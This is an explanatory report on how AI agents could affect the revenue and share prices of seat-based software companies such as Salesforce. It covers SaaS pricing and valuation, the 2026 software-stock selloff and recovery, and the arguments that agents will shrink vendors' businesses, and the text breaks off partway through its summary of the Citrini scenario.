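# AI agents and the value of public software companies: the case for disruption and its weak points

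## How seat-based software companies earn money and what their share prices assume

Most large business-software companies rent out their products over the internet instead of selling copies. The industry calls this software as a service, or SaaS, and usually charges by the seat, meaning a fixed monthly or yearly price for each person's account. Businesses keep their sales records, financial records, payroll and support requests in these programs. Investors sold software shares heavily in early 2026, and since then they have argued over what will happen to this business once AI agents do part of the work that people with paid accounts do now.

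Salesforce is a convenient example of how seat-based software companies earn money. It sells customer relationship management software, which sales and support staff use to record their customers, deals and complaints. In the year to January 31, 2026, its revenue was $41.5 billion, up 10 percent from the year before (Salesforce, 2026). About 95 percent of that came from subscriptions and support, and the rest came from professional services, such as helping customers install the software.

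### A subscription sold by the seat

Salesforce's *Sales Pricing* page lists a free basic suite and paid seats at $25, $100, $195, $395 and $550 per user per month. A customer may have anywhere from one seat to several hundred thousand. Salesforce (2026) says in its annual report that contracts usually last 12 to 36 months, and it generally bills a year in advance. A company with 1,000 seats at the $195 list price pays $2.34 million a year.

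Revenue from seats is the product of three numbers:

**revenue = customers × seats per customer × price per seat**

Because the factors multiply, offsetting a fall in one requires a larger percentage rise in another. If the company with 1,000 seats cuts them to 800, its bill falls by 20 percent, and the price per seat would have to rise by 25 percent, to about $244 a month, to restore it. If the company halved its seats, the price would have to double.

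The identity is a simplification for Salesforce. Its subscription revenue includes some software licenses, and it charges by use for a few newer products, including Agentforce, which customers use to build AI agents. These products are still a small part of the business. In February 2026, Salesforce reported $800 million in annual recurring revenue for Agentforce, up 169 percent from a year earlier and equal to about 2 percent of the company's revenue. Annual recurring revenue is the yearly value of the contracts in force on a given date, excluding one-off sales.

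Investors also closely watch net revenue retention, because it shows what existing customers do when their contracts come up for renewal. It is the amount that a company's customers from a year ago pay now, divided by what they paid then. Cancellations and dropped seats lower the figure, while extra seats, more expensive editions and price increases raise it. Clouded Judgement (2025), an investor newsletter that tracks public software companies, reported a median of 108 percent in November 2025. At that rate, the typical company would have grown by 8 percent without any new customers. Median growth over the previous twelve months was 14 percent, so existing customers probably supplied more than half of that growth.

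Small differences in annual retention compound, so $100 of revenue from today's customers becomes $216 after ten years at 108 percent retention but $43 at 92 percent. Salesforce reports attrition, the yearly loss or reduction of contract value, of about 8 percent, so its retention would be roughly 92 percent if it sold nothing more to existing customers. Anything above that has to come from more seats, more products or higher prices.

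Long contracts also delay the effect of seat cuts on revenue. A customer that signed for three years in January 2026 and then halves its support staff keeps paying for the original number of seats until January 2029. At the end of January 2026, Salesforce held contracts for $35.1 billion of revenue due within the following twelve months, about three quarters of the revenue it now expects for that year. The company warns shareholders that a downturn in new business may not show up immediately in its results, because it spreads subscription revenue over the life of each contract. Steady revenue in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about AI's effect on demand for seats.

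### Why investors paid so much for this revenue

Gross margin is the percentage of revenue left after the direct costs of delivering the product, which for an online program are mainly data centers, support staff and fees for other companies' technology. Salesforce's gross margin was 78 percent in its last fiscal year. On subscriptions and support alone it was almost 83 percent, because its professional services cost more to provide than they brought in. The median in the Clouded Judgement figures was 76 percent.

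Margins are this high because a finished program costs little to supply to one more customer. Salesforce spreads its costs over many organizations by running a single copy of its application for all of them while keeping their data separate, an arrangement called multi-tenancy. AI features weaken this advantage somewhat because every request to a language model uses computing power, and the thousandth request costs about as much as the first.

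Finding customers is the larger expense. Salesforce spent $14.3 billion on sales and marketing in the year, against $6.0 billion on research and development. Across public software companies, the median time to earn back the cost of winning a customer was 30 months, according to Clouded Judgement. Many first contracts are shorter than that, so a vendor may not have recovered its costs when the first renewal arrives. The profit comes from later renewals. With attrition steady at 8 percent a year, the average dollar of contract value lasts about twelve years. Attrition of 16 percent would cut that to about six.

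Existing customers therefore tended to spend at least as much on software the next year, usually a few percent more, and most of that revenue was left over after the cost of delivery. Investors valued software companies at high multiples, meaning a company's value divided by its yearly sales, earnings or cash flow. According to Meritech (2026), an investor newsletter, the median software company was worth 8.7 times its annual recurring revenue before the years of near-zero interest rates. By mid-August 2026 the median had fallen to 4.3, while the top ten companies had a median of 19.9. Interest rates and growth also changed over those years, so the whole fall can't be attributed to AI.

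### Why the price depends on the distant future

The standard way to get from a business to a price is the discounted cash flow method. An analyst forecasts the free cash flow for each coming year, meaning the cash left after running costs and spending on equipment. The analyst then marks each amount down for the wait and the risk, and adds the results:

**V = Σ FCFₜ/(1+r)ᵗ + terminal value**

V is the value of the company today, FCFₜ is the free cash flow in year t, and r is the discount rate, the yearly return that investors require. The sum covers the years the analyst forecasts individually, often five or ten. The terminal value covers all later years, also discounted to today's value. Analysts commonly calculate it by assuming that cash flow grows at a modest rate forever after the forecast period.

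Free cash flow can make software companies look more profitable than they are. Salesforce reported free cash flow of $14.4 billion against operating income of $8.3 billion. Part of the gap comes from the $3.5 billion it paid staff in shares, which uses no cash but reduces existing shareholders' stake in the company. The median company in Clouded Judgement's figures had an operating margin of minus 2 percent and a free cash flow margin of 19 percent. A valuation that ignores pay in shares will overstate what such companies are worth.

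The faster and longer investors expect a company to grow, the more of its share price depends on cash flow in distant years, which nobody can forecast with any confidence. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a dollar that arrives in ten years is worth 39 cents now. If a company's cash flow grows by 8 percent a year, the growth almost cancels this discount, and the twentieth year adds 71 percent as much to the company's value as the first. With no growth, the twentieth year adds only 16 percent as much.

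Doubts about a software company's business in the 2040s can move its share price in an afternoon, even if next year's forecast stays the same, because the price assumes many years of future cash flow. At the end of July 2025, the Salesforce shares in public hands, excluding those of executives, directors and holders of 5 percent or more, had a market value of about $192 billion. That was some thirteen times the company's free cash flow for the fiscal year then under way. A buyer of the whole company at that price could have expected a decent return only by believing that it would still do a good deal of business after the mid-2030s. An oil company whose field runs dry in eight years can be worth owning at a low enough multiple, but a software company at a high multiple has to keep selling its product for much longer to justify its price.

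Salesforce's latest results show how much share prices depend on expected growth. On December 2, 2026, the company reported quarterly revenue of $11.6 billion, up 13 percent, and raised its full-year forecast to between $46.25 billion and $46.4 billion, a $75 million increase at the midpoint, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). The shares still fell sharply. Wheatley (2026), in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*, attributed the drop to the company's forecast of only 8 to 10 percent growth in the next quarter.

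Part of the apparent slowdown comes from an acquisition. Informatica, a data-management company that Salesforce bought in November 2025, contributed $470 million to the latest quarter and nothing to the same quarter a year before. Without it, revenue would have grown by between 8 and 9 percent, about the pace that Salesforce now forecasts. But in February, Salesforce told investors to expect growth excluding acquisitions to speed up in the second half of the fiscal year, and a forecast of 8 to 10 percent shows little sign of that. Shareholders whose valuations assume many more years of growth may care more about the lack of acceleration than about a record quarter.

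### What AI agents add

The chat assistants of 2023 answered typed questions with text. The user then copied the answer into the program they were working in, checked it, and did the next step by hand. An AI agent does these steps itself. It opens files, gives instructions to other programs, checks the results, and tries again if something fails.

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex plan, write, test and revise software in this way. In late 2026 they often complete jobs that would take an experienced programmer a day or longer. They make it cheaper to write a program, both for the software vendor and for a customer or start-up that wants to do without the vendor.

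Office agents apply the same method to documents, spreadsheets and customer records. In a letter to shareholders, Salesforce's chief executive cites an agent at Southwest Airlines that resolves 20 percent of the airline's 20 million yearly service requests without human help, and agents at Siemens that sort through 500 sales leads a day to find the promising ones. Examples chosen for shareholders are probably among the best cases, and the Southwest agent still leaves 80 percent of requests to people or other systems.

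How an agent gets into the software matters most for the seat model. An agent can work without a screen by using an application programming interface, which lets one program send instructions to another, and per-user prices were never meant to measure that kind of traffic. Vendors have started to adjust. When Salesforce introduced its three top editions in September 2026, at $195, $395 and $550 per user per month, it included between 500,000 and 2.75 million credits for running AI agents in the packages. It also plans to give buyers of the most expensive edition an allowance for agents and apps that use its platform without going through its screens.

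Economists call it substitution when AI replaces something customers now pay a software company for, which lowers the company's revenue. They call it complementarity when AI makes the company's product more useful or leads customers to use it more, which raises revenue. For example, an airline that needs fewer support staff because an agent handles routine requests will, other things equal, renew fewer seats. But if the agent can only do its job by using the customer records and company rules already stored in the vendor's system, the airline has a new reason to keep that system and perhaps to pay more for it.

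Both effects can occur in a single sale. Salesforce advertises its support agent with the promise "Scale global service without scaling headcount," and charges only when the agent resolves a customer's issue. A buyer that acts on this promise will hire fewer people and so need fewer seats than it otherwise would. Salesforce earns more from the sale only if the fees for resolved issues exceed the subscription revenue it gives up, which may well vary from one buyer to the next.

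Each factor in the revenue identity is open to this kind of pressure. Salesforce counts among its competitors both start-ups built around AI and "would-be customers who may develop enterprise applications for internal use," either of which could reduce its number of customers. It lists falling numbers of users at its customers as a cause of attrition, and warns that new AI products may change how many workers its customers need. It has set new prices for its $195 and $395 editions to reflect the tools it added, but cheaper rivals could push prices down. But Salesforce also says that many prospective customers are reluctant to leave their present software because they have put so much money and effort into it, and the same reluctance among its own customers protects it from challengers.

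PitchBook's February 2026 analyst note, *SaaS Is Dead, Long Live SaS*, lists ten advantages that protect established vendors, including their data and the cost of switching to a competitor. It also advises buyers of public shares to avoid "seat-based value traps," companies whose shares look cheap relative to current earnings because those earnings are about to shrink. To tell a trap from a bargain, an investor has to judge whether AI will raise or lower a company's number of customers, the number of seats each customer buys, or the price per seat.

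## The fall and recovery of software shares in 2026

Software shares fell by about a quarter between January and April 2026 and had made up the loss by October. Most reports of these swings use one of two measures. The S&P 500 software and services index (the "software index") covers large US companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Salesforce and Workday. The iShares Expanded Tech-Software Sector ETF (IGV) is an exchange-traded fund, a basket of shares that investors can trade like a single share. The two include different companies in different proportions, so their percentage gains and losses often differ.

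*The SaaSpocalypse Paradox* (Dubach) and *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April* (Ehsan, 2026) give prices and percentages for IGV at its main turning points. Prices marked "about" are calculated from those percentages.

| Date | IGV share price | Change from end of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2025 peak | about $117 | +11% |
| End of 2025 | about $106 | – |
| Low of early February 2026 | $79.65 | −25% |
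| April 13, 2026 | about $79 | −26% |
| October 12, 2026 | $111.31 | +5% |

### From the autumn peak to the February selloff

Software shares were already falling before Anthropic released the products later blamed in headlines. *US software stocks tumble sparks concerns that AI trade is reshaping markets* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Kitco, dates the slide from late October 2025. Oracle lost nearly half its value between October 29 and February 5, and ServiceNow, which sells software for running IT departments and other office work, lost more than 40 percent. The technology sector as a whole fell about 10 percent from its late-October peak. Energy, materials, consumer staples and industrial shares each rose by at least 10 percent in the same months, and the S&P 500 barely moved. Some of the early weakness in software was therefore part of a wider move out of technology.

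On January 12, 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Cowork, an office agent that can build simple apps, sort through data, and edit and organize files on a user's computer. Intuit, which makes accounting and tax software, had its worst week since 2022. By January 18, software-as-a-service shares were down 15 percent for the year, according to Semafor's *Claude's new AI agent pushes down software stocks* (2026). IGV, an exchange-traded fund of software stocks, lost 15 percent in January, its worst month since 2008.

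The best-known episode began on Friday, January 30, when Anthropic released 11 plugins for Cowork. Each plugin is a set of files with instructions for the agent on how to do a certain kind of job and which tools and data to use. The plugins covered sales, finance, legal review, marketing, customer support and several other functions, and one helped users write more plugins. Anthropic had presented the release as a fairly minor update, according to *Anthropic's Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff* (Nolan, 2026).

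Prices reacted on the following Tuesday, February 3, with the first large falls in London before the US market opened. The credit-data company Experian, the London Stock Exchange Group and RELX, which owns the legal database LexisNexis, all dropped steeply. In North America, Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research and news, had the largest one-day fall in its history, reported as between 15 and 18 percent. LegalZoom, which sells legal documents and services online, fell by nearly 20 percent.

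Broader measures fell less. IGV lost 4.6 percent, its sixth straight daily fall, The Edge Singapore reported. A Goldman Sachs basket of US software shares fell 6 percent, its worst day since the tariff selloff of April 2025, and an index of financial services firms fell almost 7 percent, according to the Bloomberg text in climateerinvest's *Anthropic AI Tool Sparks Selloff From Software to Broader Market* (2026). The technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 closed 1.6 percent lower. "Software selloff" is a loose name, because several of the companies that fell most that day sell legal documents, credit records or market data.

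Zahn (2026) reported in *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week* that most of the hardest-hit companies regained part of their losses on February 4, though none returned to its level at the start of the week. The software index fell for a sixth session. Before trading opened on February 5, Reuters' *US software stocks stabilize after bruising selloff on AI disruption fears* (2026) described the sector as stabilizing, but the index lost another 4.6 percent by the close.

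Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 that same Thursday, a new model with a feature that lets several agents work on parts of one project in parallel. OpenAI released a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, within hours. ServiceNow fell 7.6 percent that day, Microsoft 5 percent and Salesforce 4.7 percent. FactSet, which sells financial data, fell 10 percent after the Anthropic release. How much either release contributed can't be determined from the date alone, because both came on the same day and the sector was already in its seventh straight fall.

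The press soon called the fall in software shares the "SaaSpocalypse," a blend of "SaaS" and "apocalypse." The term comes from Jeffrey Favuzza, who works on the equity trading desk of the investment bank Jefferies. "We call it the 'SaaSpocalypse,'" he told Bloomberg (quoted in Mishra, 2026, *Software 'SaaSpocalypse'*), describing clients who wanted to sell at any price. The "we" suggests that his colleagues already used the word, so Favuzza may have been the first to say it to a reporter rather than its inventor. A rival term, "software-mageddon," did not last.

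### The loss figures in circulation

Reports of the selloff give losses between $285 billion and $2 trillion. The figures cover different companies and different days.

| Loss in market value | Companies | Period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $285 billion | Software, financial services and asset management companies | February 3 |
| $830 billion | The software index | Six sessions, January 28 to February 4 |
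| About $1 trillion | The software index | Seven sessions, January 28 to February 5 |
| About $2 trillion | Software companies in general | Most plausibly, autumn 2025 to early February |

The first figure, $285 billion, comes from Bloomberg and covers three sectors on one day. *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI* attributes the whole amount to a 4 percent fall in the software index, which would mean the index had been worth about $7 trillion. But two days later, a larger fall of 4.6 percent added only about $170 billion to Reuters' running total of losses for the index. Even allowing for generous rounding, the numbers fit Bloomberg's wider definition better.

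The $830 billion and $1 trillion figures for losses in software stocks come from the same Reuters count, taken one trading day apart. ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall* repeats the earlier total, and Singh and Ahmed give the later one in Reuters. Both totals start on January 28, two days before Anthropic released the Cowork plugins, so headlines that attribute the full $1 trillion to the plugins include losses from before the release.

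The $2 trillion figure is the least reliable. Edwards (2026), in *Why that $2 trillion software stock wipeout didn't derail the AI bull*, places the whole loss in the first week of February. The software index lost about $1 trillion in seven sessions, so companies outside it would have had to lose about as much again. This is hard to believe because the index contains Microsoft, Oracle and most of the other large US vendors. Dubach gives the same figure alongside IGV's 32 percent fall from its September peak, and a $2 trillion loss is plausible over that period of roughly five months.

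The software index never lost more than 5 percent on any of the days in question, so the circulating claim that it fell 13 percent in one day is wrong. The largest daily fall reported that week for any software index or basket was 7 percent, in an index that JPMorgan compiles.

### The April low and the summer recovery

The rest of the stock market hardly fell. Struta (2026) reported that by February 6, another S&P index of North American software companies was down more than 20 percent for the year, while the S&P 500 was flat. Three days later, the S&P 500 closed just below its record high.

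Some traders took the speed of the fall as a sign that it was nearly over. The relative strength index compares the size of a share's recent gains and losses on a scale from 0 to 100, and a reading below 30 usually attracts buyers. The reading for S&P's software index was 18 on February 5, the lowest since 1990, according to Chase (2026). IGV dropped another 3 percent on February 11 and was at about the same level two weeks later, according to AdvisorAnalyst's *SaaSpocalypse… or Just the Next Phase of Software?* (2026). On April 13 it was still about 1 percent below its early-February low. The steep part of the fall had ended, but anyone who bought on the February 5 reading waited more than two months for a lasting gain.

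On February 20, Anthropic introduced a tool for finding and patching software vulnerabilities, and shares in security companies fell. By February 23, the software index was 25 percent below its level on the day Cowork came out. On February 24, Anthropic announced plugins that connect Cowork to existing products, including those of Salesforce, Intuit and Docusign. Software shares jumped but recovered only part of their losses.

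The software index reached its lowest point in April, more than 26 percent below its level in late January. Reuters dates the recovery from late June, but the Chinese news service 财联社's *美股软件板块也将迎来"业绩大考" 夏季狂飙能否延续？* (2026) identifies a second low on July 23, when the sector was down 22 percent for the year and ranked third from last in the S&P 500. Over the following month it rose 24 percent and ranked first, while the S&P 500 gained 3.3 percent. Chip shares fell slightly over the same weeks. Hedge funds had spent the first half of the year buying chipmakers and betting against software companies, and both positions now lost money.

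Several of the large gains followed company news. Microsoft had its best day since October 2008 after it reported its fastest cloud growth in four years on July 30. In August, reports that the private equity firm Silver Lake was in talks to buy Workday, which sells payroll and personnel software, helped lift the whole sector because investors began to ask which other vendors might attract a bid. On August 27, Salesforce rose 23 percent. Its results were unremarkable, and 鲍 pointed out in *Salesforce大涨23%引爆SaaS反弹，华尔街重新押注传统软件* that growth without acquisitions was only 6.4 percent. But the company had forecast slightly faster growth for the second half of its fiscal year, which was evidently enough for shareholders who had braced for a decline.

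The software index had its best quarter since the second quarter of 2020 from July to September. Jose (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade*, that the index rose 1.3 percent on October 6 to its highest level since November 2025. It had gained about 35 percent from its July low but was up only 5 percent for the year, while the main index of US chipmakers was up 87.5 percent.

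How strong the recovery looks depends heavily on the starting date. IGV gained 41 percent between April 13 and October 12, but it was still slightly lower than a year earlier and about 5 percent below its September 2025 peak. On October 12 a CNBC presenter said software shares had risen more than 50 percent in six months, well above the fund's gain.

### Earnings forecasts and the multiple

Analysts also raised their profit forecasts. At the end of March they expected the sector's earnings to grow 13.8 percent in 2026, according to the data company LSEG, and by early October they expected 20.6 percent. A separate consensus forecast was near 15 percent in late August, so much of the increase probably came late in the summer, after companies had reported their second-quarter results. Of the first 13 software companies in the S&P 500 to report that season, only one missed its revenue forecast.

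An increase of almost seven percentage points in expected growth sounds large next to a price gain of 41 percent, but it adds much less than that to expected earnings. If the sector earned $100 in 2025, the forecast for 2026 went from $113.80 to $120.60, or up by 6 percent:

**1.206 ÷ 1.138 ≈ 1.06**

The multiple that matters here is the price-to-earnings ratio. With earnings up 6 percent and no change in price, it would have fallen by almost 6 percent. IGV's price instead rose by 41 percent, which implies that the multiple rose by about a third:

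**1.41 ÷ 1.06 ≈ 1.33**

This is a rough estimate, since LSEG's forecast and IGV do not cover exactly the same companies. But data on 49 software companies in 中财网's *AI驱动软件股估值修复 基础设施与网络安全领涨* (2026) give a similar result. Between late June and early October, the median share price rose 45 percent, the median multiple 32 percent, and median expected earnings per share only 8 percent. Even the 8 percent overstates how much analysts raised their forecasts, because the forecasts cover the next twelve months and that period moved forward by a quarter between the two dates. For a company whose profits grow 15 percent a year, this shift adds nearly 4 percent even if analysts are no more optimistic.

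The fall at the start of the year also came mostly from a lower multiple. Two weeks before IGV traded at its April 13 price, analysts still expected double-digit earnings growth for 2026. Investors who sold at those prices were presumably worried about profits in later years, which a one-year forecast doesn't cover.

By October 8, the multiple on the software index had returned to 25.4, close to its ten-year average of 26.3. A broader North American software index had been further below its average in August, at 27 times expected earnings against 34, so whether the sector was still a bargain depended partly on the index used. Ehsan warned on October 13 that one season of weak company forecasts could erase a gain built on higher multiples, and the first weak forecast came about two weeks later.

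### The November reversal

After their October high, software shares fell on October 16 because of doubts about who would pay to build AI data centers; ServiceNow and the data-analysis company Palantir were each down about 5 percent at midday (Moadel, 2026, *Enterprise Software Stocks Fall as AI Financing Worries Spread*). On October 29, ServiceNow lost 19 percent after announcing its quarterly results. It had beaten revenue estimates and raised its target for AI sales, but investors paid more attention to slower growth in its contracts, according to Moadel (2026), in *ServiceNow Tumbles 19% as Slower Contract Growth Overshadows Raised AI Target*. Salesforce fell 6 percent the same day, though it had announced nothing.

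IGV fell 3.29 percent on Tuesday, November 17. In early trading it had already reached its lowest level in more than three months, according to the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻's *美国软件公司股价下跌，赛富时下跌5.7%* (2026). Salesforce fell 9.45 percent, the largest drop in the Dow Jones index, again without having published new results. The wider market fell less, with the S&P 500 down 1.0 percent and the Nasdaq 100 down 0.65 percent, and the chip designer Arm rose 4 percent, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bill Holdings surged 13% while enterprise software led the losers* (2026).

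Reporters offered at least three explanations for that day. AktienCheck's *Salesforce Aktie* (2026) gives two: a series of prominent technology outages had made investors worry that software companies were vulnerable to the misuse of AI, and fund managers were selling software shares to raise money for Anthropic's stock market listing, which was two days away. Baystreet.ca's *What Software Stocks Like CRM, INTU, and NOW Plunged* also cites the listing, but as a competitive threat, because Anthropic's tools help customers write and copy software. The need for cash would not by itself explain why managers sold software shares and kept chip shares. None of the three explanations is supported by trading data, and the cause remains uncertain.

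For the rest of the week chip shares did much worse. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, in the largest stock market listing ever. Chipmakers led the market down that day, and the S&P 500 fell for the fifth session in a row, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends sharply lower as Anthropic's debut fails to revive AI* (2026). Traders had also come to expect interest rates to rise in December, and higher rates lower the present value of any company's distant profits. On November 20 the chipmaker Nvidia lost 14 percent and the Nasdaq Composite, which covers nearly all shares on the Nasdaq exchange, lost 5.3 percent. Since October 6, Nvidia had fallen 47.5 percent, the Nasdaq Composite 17.9 percent and the S&P 500 11.6 percent, according to Bomey's *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (2026). Bomey lists tighter credit, doubts about AI spending,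 voters' support for data center moratoriums, and turmoil in Nvidia's leadership among the reasons.

By November 26, the software and chip groups within the S&P 500 were both slightly down for the year, with software ahead, according to a Financial Times article that the newspaper Al Bayan published in Arabic (هيربرت, 2026, *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي*). Software had been up 5 percent for the year on October 6. Chip shares had lost all of what had been one of the largest gains in the market. A Deutsche Bank strategist said investors now regarded chipmakers as they had regarded software companies six to nine months earlier. Records from State Street, a bank that holds shares for large investors, showed institutions cutting their chip holdings sharply and adding to software.

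Software companies as a group held up better than the typical seat-based vendor. The S&P 500 weights each company by its market value, so Microsoft counts for many times as much as Workday, and a recovery at Microsoft can outweigh falls at smaller vendors. In late November, Salesforce and Adobe were each still down more than 30 percent for the year, while some security companies had gained more than 70 percent.

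Salesforce's shares dropped again after it reported results on December 2, and Wheatley attributed the drop to a cautious forecast. It was the second time in five weeks that a large vendor had reported good sales but lost much of its market value because of its forecast.

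## The case that AI agents will shrink software businesses

Investors who expect AI agents to shrink software businesses think a company's share price can reasonably fall while its sales are still good. In their view, today's sales come largely from contracts that customers signed before agents worked well, and the losses will come when those contracts are up for renewal. Customers could keep their accounting systems and the argument would still hold if they bought fewer seats or bargained harder over the price, or if vendors earned less profit on each dollar of sales.

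Several analysts described parts of this view in February 2026. Forrester's *SaaS As We Know It Is Dead* lists the fears behind the selloff, including that customers will get their agents from someone other than their software vendor, that per-seat pricing will become obsolete, and that start-ups will copy complex products by "vibe coding," which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting an AI model write it. Moore, Dequadros and Puckette (2026), of Citi's wealth management business, saw bargains among the fallen shares but told clients in *CIO Weekly Bulletin* to avoid software companies without a clear AI strategy.

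The full argument has four parts. Agents may reduce the number of employees who need accounts, make it cheap for customers to write their own tools, take over work that now happens inside applications, and add computing costs that vendors didn't have before. Any one of these could hurt a vendor on its own.

### Fewer employees need fewer seats

A company that uses agents to answer support requests or prepare invoices needs fewer people for that work, and so fewer software accounts. Citrini (2026), a research newsletter for investors, gave an example in *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a fictional memo dated June 2028. In it, ServiceNow's largest customers cut 15 percent of their workforce and cancel 15 percent of their licenses. They have no complaint about the product, and they could even have bought the agents from ServiceNow.

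The one-to-one ratio is a simplification. A company that lays off warehouse staff may not cancel any ServiceNow seats, while one that closes half its support desk may cancel far more than 15 percent of its support software. The argument also depends on companies using agents to do the same work with fewer people, when some may prefer to do more work with the people they have.

Vendors could also lose the money they now earn from unused seats. Kahn (2026), in *AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI aren’t killing SaaS*, compares them to gyms, whose best customers pay for a membership but don't go. A company might pay for 1,000 seats when only 850 people ever log in. If its vendor switches to charging for use to escape the decline in seats, the vendor loses the revenue from the other 150 even if the company hasn't cut any jobs.

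### Customers build their own tools

Coding agents lower the cost of writing a program, and customers can use them as easily as vendors can. Citrini's memo puts the turning point in late 2025, when a competent developer could reproduce the core of a mid-sized vendor's product in weeks. The copy would not handle every unusual case, but it would be good enough for a chief information officer facing a $500,000 renewal to ask whether the company should build its own.

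Small, self-contained products would be replaced first. Citrini names Monday.com and Asana, which sell project management tools, and Zapier, which connects other companies' programs. In the memo, such products make up about a third of a typical large company's software spending. Start-ups also benefit from cheap code, and they can undercut established vendors because they have no old products or large sales forces to pay for.

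Kahn doubts that many large companies will build their own software. He argues that a manufacturer doesn't want to create and maintain its own planning software, even if AI does most of the programming, because the project would still take money and scarce engineers away from its real business. Struta quotes Dan Ives of Wedbush Securities, who called the February prices a "doomsday scenario" and expected many customers to refuse to put their data at risk in a migration. Both objections are more persuasive for payroll than for a project tracker, because a payroll bug can leave thousands of people without their wages.

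### Agents turn applications into databases

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, made the best-known version of this argument more than a year before the selloff, in a podcast interview with the investors Bill Gurley and Brad Gerstner. Windows Central's *Hey, why do I need Excel?* quotes him as saying that business applications "are essentially CRUD databases with a bunch of business logic." CRUD stands for create, read, update and delete, the four things a program can do with a stored record. Business logic means the rules that govern those changes, such as which manager has to approve a discount.

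Nadella expected the rules to move out of the applications and into AI agents. An agent would then update several databases in one task, regardless of which vendor supplied each one. Once all the logic was in what he called the AI tier, customers would start to replace the databases too. He therefore thought the idea of a business application would "probably" collapse in the agent era. According to Forward Future, an AI newsletter, he has also said the application layer will "collapse down into agents."

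The last step of this argument would hurt a vendor much more than the early ones. A sales manager who asks an agent for a forecast never opens Salesforce, so new screens and features are worth less to her. Her company still needs the customer records and pays for them. The vendor loses the contract only when the company can move the records to a cheaper database, and Nadella gave little reason to think that moving them would be easy.

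Kahn considers the early steps plausible. He writes that Anthropic's Claude Cowork uses existing software as a tool, so customers still need that software, but some may choose Cowork over an upgrade to Salesforce's Agentforce or Microsoft's Copilot. The vendor would then keep its old revenue but lose the growth reflected in its share price.

*The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) offers an economic theory of why agents might break up large software suites. A company that wants twenty programs to exchange data may have to connect them in pairs, which can take up to 190 connections. If all twenty follow one shared protocol for working with agents, each needs only one connection, for a total of twenty. The number of pairwise connections grows with the square of the number of programs, while the number needed with a shared protocol grows in proportion to it. One reason to buy everything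 from a single vendor is that its products already work together, which matters less when programs from different vendors are easy to connect.

The cost of checking the agents' work can cancel out the saving. Klein and Wieczorek's result holds only if the cost of checking a task grows more slowly than the number of programs the task involves. If a task across ten programs costs ten times as much to check as a task in one, the result no longer holds. They also accept that the cost of leaving a system of record, the software that holds a company's authoritative data, can keep much of the old arrangement in place. Both founded Mantix, which builds infrastructure for this kind of agent, so they have a commercial interest in the prediction.

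Nadella has an interest too, since Microsoft sells agents as well as applications, and his remarks described what Microsoft itself was trying to do. He has since put the point more mildly. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, after Microsoft's 2026 developer conference, he answered the question "Is software dead?" by saying he thought it was alive. He explained that vendors had built the data, rules and screens as one unit and now had to rebuild their products so that agents could use the data directly. Microsoft has done this with the database beneath its office programs, and it charges by use when its Cowork agent uses that database. Nadella therefore expects the traditional application to disappear, but not its vendor's revenue.

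### AI features raise vendors' costs

Vendors pay for the computing power that AI features use, which threatens their high gross margins. Nadella told Stratechery that Microsoft went more than a decade without raising the price of its office subscription because better hardware and software kept lowering its costs, but he no longer counts on those savings. He concluded that "there is real marginal cost to software" because a thousand agents that query a database day and night use far more computing power than people who open a program now and then.

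Suppose a vendor charges $100 for a seat that costs $22 to supply, a gross margin of 78 percent, which is about the same as Salesforce's. If AI features add $10 in computing costs and competition prevents a price increase, the vendor's gross profit falls from $78 to $68, or by 13 percent, while its revenue stays the same. Raising the price to $110 would restore the $78 profit, but the margin would still fall to 71 percent, so investors who value the company on its revenue would get less profit for each dollar of sales.

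Analysts at UBS expected this to begin in 2026. According to a summary of their note on Innerloop Wiki (2026), a website that collects investment research, they predicted lower gross margins, a shift away from seat-based pricing, and faster and more extensive rebuilding of vendors' main products. UBS thought other analysts might be too optimistic in forecasting flat gross margins and operating margins about one percentage point higher. The same website puts the AI revenue of public application companies, excluding Microsoft, at about $2 billion three years into the AI boom. That is equal to less than 1% of the $290 billion in combined revenue of the ten largest SaaS companies, so AI products were not yet earning enough to offset much damage elsewhere.

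### How the four effects combine

Each effect reduces a different part of a vendor's business, and the other parts can stay as they are.

| Change | What the vendor loses | What can stay the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customers employ fewer people | Seats | Number of customers, price per seat |
| Customers build their own tools | Whole contracts, or part of the price | Customers' staff numbers |
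| Agents work across applications | Upgrades and pricing power | Customers, their staff and the stored data |
| AI features use computing power | Gross margin | Revenue |

AI could reduce a software vendor's revenue or profit even if its customers don't cut staff. A hospital that is hiring more nurses could replace its scheduling program with one it wrote itself. A bank could keep all its employees and renew all its contracts but refuse every upgrade because its staff use the software through an outside agent. A vendor could also sell more seats but earn less on them if customers used its AI features heavily.

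When several of the effects occur together, moderate losses add up quickly. If a vendor loses 10 percent of its customers, the remaining customers cut 10 percent of their seats, and the price per seat falls by 10 percent, its revenue drops by 27 percent:

**0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729**

If the vendor's gross margin also slips from 78 to 70 percent, its gross profit falls by about 35 percent. The example is hypothetical, but it shows how someone can be very pessimistic about a vendor without predicting a dramatic change in any single factor.

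### The Citrini scenario

Citrini published its memo on February 22, 2026, after working out the idea with Alap Shah, who had posed the original question. The preface calls it a scenario and not a prediction. The scenario starts with software and ends in a crash of the whole economy.

In the scenario, most companies have already set their 2026 software budgets by the time coding agents improve, so the first hard negotiations come in the middle of 2026. Vendors grant large discounts. Their customers are also laying off office workers and canceling the software licenses those workers used. In October 2026 ServiceNow reports that growth in new contracts has slowed from 23 to 14 percent, and its shares fall 18 percent. It lays off 15 percent of its staff and spends the savings on AI. Other companies do the same, and better AI lets all of them cut more jobs.

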